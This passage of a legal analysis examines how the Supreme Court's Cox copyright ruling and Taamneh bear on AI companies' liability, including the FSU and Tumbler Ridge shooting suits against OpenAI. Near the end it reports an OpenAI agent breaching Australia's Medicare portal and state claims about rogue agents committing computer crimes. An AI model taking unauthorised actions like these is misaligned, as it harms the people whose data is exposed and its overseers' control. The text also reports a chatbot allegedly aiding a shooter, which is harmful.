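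Cox had done neither, because it had discouraged infringement, however feebly, and people use the internet for many things besides piracy. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it was not enough to make Cox liable. Thomas traced this rule to *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a case about an unlicensed silent film of *Ben Hur*. The film's maker was liable for the cinemas' showings because its advertisements had invited them. The Court said that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans would not have been enough.

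Thomas's main reason for stopping at two grounds was that Congress normally says so explicitly when it wants to impose secondary liability, and the Copyright Act does not mention it. The Court would keep the forms it had already recognised but was "loath to expand" them. He added that the two grounds, inducement and tailored service, match two provisions of the Patent Act.

The decision is only ten pages long, but it rejected a further ground for contributory liability that appeals courts had recognized for over 50 years: knowing of an infringement and materially contributing to it. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) objects that the majority rejected this ground without discussing it. The majority's list of two grounds comes from Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Grokster*, in which she wrote for three justices and did not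 suggest that these were the only grounds.

Ochoa also thinks the majority overlooked the difference between a product and a service. Sony's dealings with a Betamax buyer ended at the sale, but Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers, so a court could reasonably ask whether Cox should have cut off a subscriber once it learned what that subscriber was doing. This criticism seems right to the extent that the majority relied on the Betamax case. It applies even more strongly to a chatbot company, which responds to its users one message at a time.

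### Sotomayor's alternative

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but wanted to keep common-law aiding and abetting as a third ground for liability. She pointed out that *Grokster* had expressly left room for other common-law rules.

She gave two examples of internet providers that would not be liable under the majority's rule. The first sells a connection to a company that it knows runs a website containing nothing but pirated material. The second sells one to a customer who tells it that a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy.

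She warned that the ruling "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". The provision protects internet providers from liability if they terminate repeat infringers. Providers that face no liability have no reason to meet that condition. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the provision would no longer have any effect. Thomas replied that the DMCA only creates defences, and that under its terms a provider's failure to qualify does not count against it. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why Congress would have written a defence that internet providers didn't need.

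Her warning is most convincing for companies that only provide internet access. Ochoa expects companies that host material, such as YouTube, to keep removing it when notified, because they can still face direct and vicarious claims. Neither type of claim requires intent, and the safe harbour protects against both.

Under Sotomayor's approach, a court could infer intent if the defendant knew that the wrong was certain, or substantially certain, to follow. Cox would not be liable under this test because it knew too little about who was infringing. Each notice identified only an internet connection, so the infringer might have been anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet providers with thousands of their own subscribers. The labels had therefore proved at most that Cox was indifferent, which is not enough for aiding and abetting.

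The choice between the two approaches made no difference to Cox, but it could matter a great deal to an AI company. A chatbot company may not know a user's real name, but it knows which account made a request, what the user typed and how its system answered. Suppose its staff have reviewed the account of a user who requests the full text of a new novel every week and sells the copies. Sotomayor might well find that continuing to serve that user was aiding and abetting. Under the majority's rule, the company would not be contributorily liable unless it had encouraged the copying or offered a service with no substantial lawful use.

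### Copyright owners drop their claims

The Congressional Research Service expected *Cox* to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for infringement by their users. Within five months, several of the largest plaintiffs had stopped trying to do so, at least under the earlier legal theory.

In New York, OpenAI asked Judge Stein to rule against the claims that it had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. The New York Times and the Daily News agreed to dismissal before he ruled, and they cannot bring those claims again. They also asked to add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft, but Stein refused in August 2026 because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*). Because that reason was procedural, another plaintiff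 could still try similar theories in a new case. Ziff Davis also dropped its claim, but it can sue again over newer models such as GPT-5.

The publishers suing Cohere, a Canadian AI company, also dropped their contributory claims, though their case for inducement had seemed reasonable. In November 2025, before *Cox*, Judge Colleen McMahon had accepted their allegations that Cohere promoted its system's ability to search the web for the latest news, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025). But looking up news is not in itself infringement, so this marketing is much weaker evidence of inducement than Grokster's pursuit of Napster's users. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* predicts that most of the remaining contributory claims against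 AI companies will go the same way.

In July 2026 Midjourney relied on *Cox* to seek judgment on the film studios' contributory claims, arguing that neither Disney nor Warner had alleged that it affirmatively encouraged infringement (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026)). The studios replied that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, which they said was about internet providers and still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Midjourney filed its last brief on 25 August, and no ruling appears to have been published by early December.

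Meanwhile, on 29 September a magistrate judge approved a procedure that requires Midjourney to copy the pictures and videos used to train five versions of its model into storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). A win on the motion would not end the case, because the studios also have direct and vicarious claims.

In May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss either the direct or the secondary claims that the same studios brought against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. He wrote that they had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts" of both kinds of infringement, according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) notes that the alleged outputs included "near perfect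 likenesses" of the studios' characters.

Copyright owners can also avoid the problem by suing over what a company did itself. Strike 3 Holdings, which makes adult films, alleges that Meta used a file-sharing network to download at least 2,396 films owned by Strike 3 and a partner to train AI models, and shared them with other people in the process. Meta argued that employees, contractors or visitors might have downloaded them for personal use. Judge Eumi Lee was not persuaded, finding in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the pattern of downloads suggested a coordinated effort to gather data. On one day, connections that Strike 3 attributed to Meta downloaded pornography, *Teen Titans Go* and *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*, as if a program had been searching for the word "teen".

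### Two claims that survived

*Nazemian v. NVIDIA* shows how a plaintiff can still argue that a service is tailored to infringement. NVIDIA, which sells chips for AI, also offers NeMo Megatron, a software toolkit for building language models. The toolkit allegedly included scripts, or small programs, that downloaded The Pile, a collection of training data, and prepared it for use. The Pile contained pirated books, and their authors sued.

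NVIDIA compared its toolkit to Cox's internet service, since both have many lawful uses, but the writers suing NVIDIA had complained only about the scripts. On 5 May 2026 the court accepted that the scripts might have no lawful use and let the contributory claim continue, according to Frankfurt Kurnit (2026). It also allowed the inducement claim. NVIDIA said it had not advertised any infringing use, but the court held that advertising is only one example of inducement and that distributing code to fetch the files could be another (Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026)).

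The result depends on which part of a product the court examines. If plaintiffs can isolate one small part, a general-purpose product's other uses protect it much less. The court had to assume the plaintiffs' account of the scripts was true, but NVIDIA may be able to disprove it. The Pile also contained Wikipedia articles and patent documents, so a script that downloads it could have some lawful use.

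*Grecco v. Twitter* is harder to reconcile with *Cox*. Michael Grecco's photography company said it had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about copies of his pictures and that Twitter had done nothing. Six days after the Supreme Court's decision, a California judge let all three of the company's theories of infringement continue. The judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit concludes that a company with an active system for handling complaints is in a better position than one that ignores them.

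That is sensible practical advice but a doubtful reading of *Cox*. Thomas wrote that a provider is not liable just because it knew of infringement and took "insufficient action to prevent it", and doing nothing is clearly insufficient action. Ochoa thinks that, taken literally, *Cox* protects even a company that knows about specific infringing files unless it takes some affirmative step to promote infringement. Twitter's silence could be relevant alongside other evidence that it wanted the infringement to continue, as the missing filters were in *Grokster*. An appeals court may well reject the footnote if the contributory claim rests on silence alone.

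### Vicarious liability after *Cox*

The Supreme Court did not decide when a company is vicariously liable, which depends on control and profit. The Fourth Circuit had ruled for Cox on the profit requirement. Subscribers paid a flat monthly fee, so Cox would have earned the same if all of them had stopped infringing. The labels showed that file-sharing made up 13% of Cox's traffic and that subscribers with 20 or more infringement notices paid higher fees because they used more data. The Fourth Circuit replied that people also pay for fast connections to stream films or play games, and no evidence showed that anyone had chosen Cox, or paid it more, in order to infringe.

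The labels asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a company meets the profit requirement for vicarious liability if it expects to profit from the business in which the infringement occurs. The Court declined to hear the question in June 2025, but that does not mean it agreed with the Fourth Circuit. Ochoa predicts that copyright owners will now concentrate on vicarious claims. He thinks the reasoning in *Cox* ought to protect internet providers from those too, but the decision does not require it. According to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026), the studios have already told the court that Midjourney's motion does not address vicarious liability.

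An AI company that runs its own model has far more control than Cox did. Cox could cut off a connection, but it could not tell one person in a household from another or remove one song and leave everything else. Midjourney receives each request before it makes a picture, and it can refuse the request, block the finished picture, change the model or ban the user. Most courts treat the power to end a user's access as enough control, so a company with all these powers would probably meet the control requirement.

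Profit will be harder to prove. Like Cox, a chatbot company that charges a flat fee can argue that it earns the same whether a subscriber asks for song lyrics or a recipe. The studios would have to show that the chance to make pictures of Batman attracts customers, and could look for evidence in Midjourney's marketing or in how often subscribers ask for famous characters. They are suing in California, where the binding *Napster* decision accepted the prospect of income from a growing number of users as a financial benefit. A vicarious claim would be harder to bring against a company that gives away a model's weights, since it usually earns no fee and can't supervise people who run the model themselves.

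Every form of secondary liability also requires that someone infringed directly. If a court decides that a fan who makes one picture of Batman for his bedroom wall is making fair use of the character, Midjourney cannot be secondarily liable for that picture.

### Do the limits carry over to injury claims?

| | *Taamneh* | *Smith & Wesson* | *Cox* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged wrongdoers | Islamic State | Gun dealers who supplied traffickers | Subscribers who shared music |
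| What the company knew or allegedly knew | That the group used its platform | That some dealers broke the law | Which connections infringers had used |
| What could have made it liable | Conscious and culpable participation | Conscious and culpable participation | Inducement or a tailored service |
| Main source of the rule | Federal terrorism statute and common law | Federal gun and criminal statutes and common law | Copyright precedents and patent law |

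A lawyer defending an AI company can point out that in all three cases, the justices did not want to make a company pay for its customers' wrongs merely because it knew about them and did too little. The same justice wrote two of the opinions, and nobody dissented from the result in any of the cases. Sotomayor used *Taamneh*, which concerned terrorists, and *Smith & Wesson*, which concerned gun dealers, to decide a copyright dispute over music. The lawyer might argue that courts can likewise use the reasoning from that dispute in a case about violence.

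But Thomas's majority opinion in *Cox* does not cite either of the earlier decisions. It relies on copyright precedents and the Patent Act rather than a general principle about helping wrongdoers. Thomas mainly argued that courts should hesitate to add secondary liability to a statute when Congress has not done so. That argument has little force in a negligence case, because judges developed most of negligence law. *Taamneh* is therefore the more useful precedent for a defendant in an injury suit, and *Cox* adds fairly little to it.

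The difference could decide a case. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write threatening messages to his former wife. She complains to the company twice, with copies of the messages, but it leaves his account open. If copyright's rule applied, she would lose a lawsuit against the company at once, because the chatbot has many lawful uses and the company never promoted it for stalking.

Under *Taamneh* she would have a better chance, though still not a good one. She can identify one user, one victim and particular messages, detail that Mexico could not provide. The company's role was also more than passive, since its system wrote the threats. The relatives in *Taamneh* had not alleged that Twitter advised Islamic State, whereas a chatbot can give a user detailed advice on how to frighten someone. The company would answer that no employee wanted to help the user, and that automatic replies are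 not conscious participation. A court might accept this argument for the period before her first complaint but find it less convincing after her second.

Her negligence claim would not depend on any of this, because it concerns the company's own carelessness and she would not have to prove that the company meant to help him. She would have to show that it owed her a duty of care and that a reasonable company would have suspended the account. Duty is the serious obstacle, because American courts are often reluctant to make one person responsible for protecting another from a third person's crime. The company could cite Thomas's remark in *Taamneh* that nobody had identified a duty to cut off customers. She could reply that Twitter carried other people's messages, while this company's own system composed the threats and so helped to create the danger. A state court would have to choose between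 those descriptions under its own law, because neither *Taamneh* nor *Cox* settles the question.

The events of 25 March 2026 show how separate the two kinds of claim are. The Supreme Court overturned the finding against Cox, and the jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent in how they had designed Instagram and YouTube. Those platforms have many harmless uses, which would have counted heavily in the companies' favour under the rule on tailored services. But the jury had to decide whether the companies had been careless, and a product can have lawful uses and still be carelessly designed.

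It is not clear whether any court has yet relied on *Cox* in an injury case. Trademark cases may show sooner how broadly courts will apply the decision. The Supreme Court held in *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982) that a company is liable if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa points out that this is almost the same rule the Court rejected in *Cox*, and he expects appeals courts to disagree about whether it survives. If judges refuse to apply *Cox* even to trademarks, which, like copyrights, are intellectual property protected by federal statute, defendants will have difficulty arguing that it applies to state negligence claims.

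*Cox* has also changed what a company risks by monitoring its users. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic, the judge had allowed a contributory claim partly because the company might have learned from its filters when users obtained lyrics. After *Cox*, an AI company that looks for infringement and finds it is not liable for contributory infringement on that knowledge alone. In a negligence case, however, records from monitoring can still be the claimant's best evidence. If a company's software flags a user who is planning to hurt someone, and an employee reads the conversation and closes the file, the victim could use that file to show that the company knew about the danger and did not act.

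## 2026: the shooting suits, and what the copyright rules would mean for them

OpenAI is defending suits over two mass shootings, one in Canada and one in Florida, in which the shooter had used ChatGPT. The company had found the Canada shooter's use of ChatGPT worrying enough to ban the account before the attack, but its staff appear to have noticed nothing before the Florida shooting. No court appears to have ruled on liability in either set of cases by early December 2026.

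### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, who had pleaded not guilty by the time the first suit was filed, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Vandana Joshi, the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the men killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in Tallahassee on 10 May 2026. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI in August, according to Sutton (2026), *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins have sued in the same court, and each *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant.

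Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained. It alleges that Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT over several months, in which he brought up loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. ChatGPT allegedly identified his stepmother's guns from photographs, explained how to use them, told him when the student union was busiest and described what makes a shooting national news. On the day of the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at FSU and what would happen to the shooter. ChatGPT answered both questions, and OpenAI's system did not send the conversation to a human reviewer.

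Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner. But the three answers the complaint quotes at length are factual in tone, and none urges him to do anything. By her own account, ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist and twice gave him suicide hotline details. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that he got neutral answers to questions "not obviously asked with murderous intent". OpenAI says that ChatGPT supplied only publicly available information, according to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*.

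That fairly describes most of the messages taken one at a time, but Joshi's case depends on reading them together. Her lawyers will have many to draw on. According to Orlando Weekly, the news site Florida Phoenix reviewed 13,000 messages, dating from March 2024 to minutes before the shooting.

Joshi is suing OpenAI for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, negligent design, failure to warn, negligent entrustment and wrongful death. Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as car keys to a drunk friend. She accuses ChatGPT of "co-conspiring" with Ikner but does not sue OpenAI for aiding and abetting him, probably because in Florida that claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong.

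In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting. It argued that it could not have known about the planned attack and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The suit is almost certainly Joshi's, because Law360 reported in October that a widow whose husband died in the shooting had told a federal court that the First Amendment could not protect OpenAI. Whether OpenAI cited *Cox* or *Taamneh* is unclear, and the judge does not appear to have ruled.

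### Florida's own suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reviewing Ikner's chats. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". The difficulty is that ChatGPT is not a person, and a prosecutor would normally have to prove that someone at OpenAI had a guilty state of mind.

The state's civil suit avoids that problem. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June, names OpenAI and Altman. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, summarises the allegations. Florida says that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered suicide instructions to children. The state wants the court to find that OpenAI broke its consumer protection law, created a public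 nuisance and breached a duty of care to Florida consumers, and to order the company to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

Joshi has to connect ChatGPT to one man's death, but Florida can focus its consumer protection claim on what OpenAI told the public. In September a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so a Florida judge will apply Florida law to it.

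### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI has admitted that it had banned her account because of how she used ChatGPT. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that she got around the ban by opening a second account. Victims and their families sued OpenAI in federal court in California, alleging that it negligently failed to report her conversations to the police.

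Witnesses to the shooting brought 30 more suits in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation and said the province intended to join the litigation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the cases so that courts in British Columbia can hear them. It points out that the witnesses and records are there, and that the cases raise questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. But in a copyright suit brought by Canadian news publishers, OpenAI argued that an American court should hear the case. Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

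The two positions do not formally conflict, since the best place to hear a case depends on its facts. But each probably also suits OpenAI for other reasons. American fair use is broader than the Canadian equivalent, and Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, which American juries can set very high. If the shooting cases move to Canada, OpenAI will probably lose the use of Section 230 and the First Amendment. Its willingness to take that risk suggests that it does not expect those defences to succeed, or that it fears a California jury more.

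### The Florida facts under the *Cox* test

The same facts can lead to very different results depending on which rule a court applies. Suppose that Joshi can prove what she alleges about the messages and that nobody at OpenAI read them before the shooting.

If Florida applied copyright's rule on contributory liability to injuries, the plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI encouraged violence or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. The complaint itself says that Ikner used ChatGPT for lawful purposes such as homework, workout routines and advice on his hair. OpenAI would win at once, even if an employee had read every message and done nothing.

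Joshi could try the approach that worked against NVIDIA, where the plaintiffs isolated a few scripts within a larger toolkit. But no separate part of ChatGPT exists to help people commit murder. She could also argue that OpenAI encouraged the shooter through the chatbot's supportive replies. That argument is more interesting, because neither Cox nor Sony talked to a customer about his plans. However, inducement requires a company to aim to promote the wrongful act, and a chatbot's reply is poor evidence of what the company wanted. Evidence that OpenAI had advertised a chatbot for people who wanted revenge would change the result.

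### *Rice v. Paladin* and the *Taamneh* test

A publisher once supplied almost exactly that kind of evidence. In 1993 a contract killer, James Perry, murdered a woman in Maryland, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The boy's father, who wanted to inherit money from a medical malpractice settlement, had hired Perry. Perry had followed the book *Hit Man*, published by Paladin Enterprises, and the victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting him.

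Paladin argued that the First Amendment protected the book, and for the purposes of that argument it conceded that it had intended criminals to use the instructions and that the book had helped Perry. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim and sent the case back for trial. It also thought a jury could find that the book's only genuine use was to help people commit murder. Paladin settled in 1999, shortly before the trial, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

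*Rice* helps Joshi by showing that free speech does not always protect factual instructions. On intent, though, it mostly helps OpenAI. Paladin would probably have lost even under the *Cox* test, because it had conceded its intent and its book arguably had no lawful use. OpenAI has not conceded intent, and people mostly use its product for lawful purposes. The Fourth Circuit expected that publishers and broadcasters would almost never face comparable evidence of intent.

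Under *Taamneh*, a company is liable only if it consciously and culpably participated in the wrong. It need not have advertised the wrong or sold a product with no other use. The most important facts are how closely the company's help was connected to the attack and what the company knew.

Joshi is in a good position to show a connection to the attack. The relatives in *Taamneh* could not connect Twitter to the nightclub attack, while she alleges that ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions about his own guns and the building he attacked. Her case is weak on knowledge. OpenAI had the messages on its servers, but Twitter also stored Islamic State's posts, and the Supreme Court did not think that made Twitter a conscious participant. Courts usually treat what employees learn at work as the company's knowledge, but they have not settled whether the same applies to what a chatbot could infer from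 a conversation.

In the Canadian case, by contrast, OpenAI knew enough to ban Van Rootselaar, but the suits mainly blame it for staying silent, and the ban suggests that it did not want to help her. Silence rarely amounts to aiding and abetting unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. On the public facts, neither shooting fits the *Taamneh* test for aiding and abetting well. A plaintiff would have a much stronger case if employees had read a user's plans and left the account open, and the system had then helped with those plans.

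### If OpenAI is directly responsible for the output

Under the Munich court's reasoning about song lyrics, OpenAI would be the maker of the answers Ikner received, because he typed short questions and OpenAI's system composed the replies. This would be true regardless of what OpenAI's staff knew.

That finding would help Joshi overcome only one defence, Section 230, which she expects OpenAI to raise. Her complaint argues that the statute should not apply because ChatGPT communicates with users and reasons for them instead of storing what others have posted, and because OpenAI is responsible for creating the information on which it trains ChatGPT. The second reason is badly put, since other people wrote most of what chatbots train on. A better argument would be that OpenAI's system created the answers.

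Even if OpenAI is treated as the maker of the answers, Joshi still has to show that giving them was a legal wrong. An unlicensed copy of a song infringes copyright even if the lyrics are on a hundred websites, so public availability would be no defense in a copyright case. The fact that the information about guns was public could help OpenAI a great deal in Joshi's case, because an accurate description of a gun is not a tort.

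It could also strengthen OpenAI's First Amendment defence, because courts are wary of punishing people for repeating true, public facts. In *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, another federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss tort claims on First Amendment grounds, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains. Her ruling does not bind the court in Tallahassee.

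### Negligence

OpenAI mainly argues that it had no duty to warn. This addresses only half of Joshi's negligence claim, because she also blames OpenAI for helping Ikner.

The law generally favours OpenAI on the failure to raise the alarm. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient. A student had told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman, and he later did. But in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to impose a similar duty on a psychiatrist, partly because violence is so hard to predict. If a psychiatrist who has met the patient owes no such duty, a chatbot company has a strong argument that it owes none either. Florida has since changed its rules for mental health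 professionals by statute, but the change does not affect chatbot companies.

*Tarasoff* may also help explain why OpenAI would prefer not to defend the Tumbler Ridge cases in California. The decision concerned a therapist's relationship with a patient, so a court would have to extend it a long way, but it gives the families a famous California case to start from.

Joshi also bases the duty on OpenAI's stated mission to ensure that advanced AI benefits "all of humanity", arguing that the company thereby undertook to protect the public. CyberScoop reports the related argument that OpenAI's founders set it up on the premise that its models needed strong guardrails. The alleged undertaking is the weakest part of her claim, because a court will normally enforce one only if someone relied on it or if careless performance made the danger worse. She does not say that her husband relied on OpenAI's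 mission.

For her claim about the help ChatGPT gave, she can rely on the duty the judge in *Garcia* accepted, to take precautions against a foreseeable risk of one's own making, and does not need a duty to warn. OpenAI's statement that it could not have known Ikner's plan does not fully answer her claim, because negligence also covers what a reasonable company would have discovered.

How much a reasonable company would discover depends partly on how rare dangerous users are. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 100 are planning a shooting, and the company's software detects 99 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others. The company would then have flagged 99 dangerous users and about 50,000 harmless ones, including novelists, hunters and students writing about gun control. It could afford to have people read all those conversations, but it could not sensibly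 report every flagged user to the police. On these made-up but plausible numbers, it is easier to call a company careless for not reviewing flagged conversations than for not reporting them.

Causation may be the hardest element to prove. Joshi has to show that Chabba would probably have lived if ChatGPT had refused to help. Ikner already had access to the guns, could have found most of the information elsewhere, and presumably knew roughly when his student union was busy. The complaint says that he first tried to fire a shotgun, following ChatGPT's instructions, but it did not fire and he switched to a handgun. Advice about the shotgun therefore can't have caused the death. A jury could more easily believe that months of sympathetic conversation made him more determined, or that a human reviewer who saw the last day's questions would have called the police in time.

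If she proves negligence, OpenAI might have to pay for the whole loss. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), which arose from a shooting in a Walmart car park, Florida's Supreme Court did not let careless businesses reduce the damages they owed by putting part of the blame on the gunman. The legislature has since changed the rule for property owners, but it isn't obvious that the change would apply to a chatbot company.

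### Design defect

A design claim focuses on how OpenAI built ChatGPT rather than on what it knew about Ikner. Florida allows injured bystanders as well as buyers to bring such claims. The complaint notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "product" on its website, but that doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is legally a product.

The safer designs Joshi lists include software that judges a user's intent, a memory that looks for dangerous patterns across conversations, and human review of threats to other people. The memory proposal is awkward for plaintiffs as a group, because families suing in San Francisco blame ChatGPT's memory for making vulnerable users dependent on it, while Joshi blames ChatGPT for failing to put together what Ikner had told it. Both claims could be right, since a company can use memory to make a chatbot more engaging without using it to detect danger. But OpenAI will ask juries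 whether it was supposed to limit ChatGPT's memory or use it to look for danger.

Her claim is strongest when it concerns the lack of human review, because OpenAI could add reviewers without deciding which subjects people may discuss. If she argued that ChatGPT should refuse to talk about past school shootings, her claim would be much closer to the one in the mushroom book case, which the court treated as a complaint about ideas. She has to prove causation, as in a negligence claim, but she may not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, depending on how the judge defines a defect.

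### When no third party did anything wrong

In the shooting cases, someone other than OpenAI committed a terrible wrong. Two other patterns of harm involve no such person, so *Cox* and *Taamneh* are irrelevant to them.

In the first kind of case, an output injures the user. For example, the Florida pastor blames ChatGPT for the blood clot in his lung. He alleges that it gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care as a result, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. OpenAI cannot blame a criminal for his injury, and the allegedly wrong advice is much easier to criticise than an accurate answer about a gun. The company can still argue that he should have seen a doctor. A jury would have to decide how reasonable it was to trust ChatGPT, and what OpenAI had told users about trusting it.

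In the second, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) does something no user intended. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

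Secondary liability needs a primary wrongdoer, and software can't be one, because the law does not treat it as a person. A judge could compare the agent to an employee, whose employer is liable for wrongs committed on the job, but that would be a large extension of the rule. A simpler question is whether OpenAI was careless in how it trained, tested or confined the agent. Copyright's test for direct infringement, which depends on who caused the particular act, would point to OpenAI even more clearly than it does with chatbots, because nobody chose to break into the Medicare portal in the way that a customer chooses which programme to record on a video recorder.

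Damages are a bigger obstacle in such a case. If an agent only views data it should not have seen, the people affected may have suffered no loss that a negligence court would compensate. Product liability also excludes most purely financial losses. A delay in reporting the breach would increase the damages only if it caused further harm.

| | A user attacks others (the FSU shooting) | An output injures the user (the pastor) | An agent does what nobody asked (the Medicare portal) |
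|---|---|---|---|
| *Cox* | Company wins unless it encouraged violence or its service has no real lawful use | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| *Taamneh* | Company wins unless it knowingly and culpably helped | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Direct responsibility for output | Weakens Section 230, but accurate words are seldom a tort | Weakens Section 230, and false advice may be careless | Points to the company, since no user chose the act |
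| Negligence | Duty and causation are difficult | The user's own fault is the main dispute | Carelessness may be provable, but damage may be slight |
| Design defect | Turns on missing safeguards | Turns on whether advice is a product | Turns on how the company confined the agent |

State governments can sue without waiting for an individual victim. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October complain about rogue agents committing computer crimes, citing the company's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If that claim succeeds, it could cover dangerous testing that has not yet injured anybody, unlike an ordinary negligence claim.

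### What each rule does to safeguards

These rules also give companies different reasons to look for dangerous users. Suppose ten users of a chatbot plan attacks in a given year, and the victims of each attack could recover $10 million from the company if it were liable. A monitoring team would prevent eight of the attacks. In each of the other two cases, an employee would read the conversation, misjudge it and take no action.

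| Rule | Company pays without a team | Company pays with a team |
|---|---|---|
| *Cox* | $0 | $0 |
| Liability only for dangers the company knew about | $0 | $20 million |
| Negligence, if a reasonable company would monitor | $100 million | $0 to $20 million |
| Liability for every harmful output, regardless of fault | $100 million | $20 million |

Under *Cox*, the company would pay the team's wages without reducing its damages. A company might still hire a team to protect its reputation or prevent deaths, and the team could look for misuse without creating evidence against the company. A copyright defendant with no filter would take only a small risk, since under *Grokster* a missing filter matters only alongside other evidence of intent.

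The second row has the worst incentives, because the same monitoring that let the company prevent eight attacks would make it liable for $20 million. *Taamneh* is less harsh because it requires culpable participation as well as knowledge, so a company that misjudged two conversations in good faith should win. But a plaintiff can build an aiding and abetting claim only on what the company knew, so some lawyers would advise the company not to find out. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as the Second Circuit did in YouTube's case, but only if the company was avoiding something in particular. That makes it harder to hold a company liable if it simply never sets up a monitoring team.

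Negligence gives companies a good reason to monitor if courts treat a failure to look as carelessness. The lower figure in that row applies if the team's two mistakes were reasonable. Plaintiffs will use the closed files against the company either way. A company that monitors therefore runs some extra risk in the cases it gets wrong, but it should have far fewer of them.

Liability regardless of fault also encourages monitoring, because the company gains nothing by staying ignorant. But the company would have to pay even when it could not reasonably have done more, so it might refuse to discuss guns, medicine or depression with anybody, including the many people with good reasons to ask. Such overblocking could do more harm here than in copyright, where owners lose little if a filter blocks too many song lyrics. A lonely teenager, for example, may be much worse off if a chatbot refuses to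 talk about loneliness.

Consumer protection suits like Florida's work differently because they penalise companies for promising more than they deliver. OpenAI could reduce its liability by making ChatGPT safer or by promising less. Promising less is cheaper, though it might at least make parents more careful.

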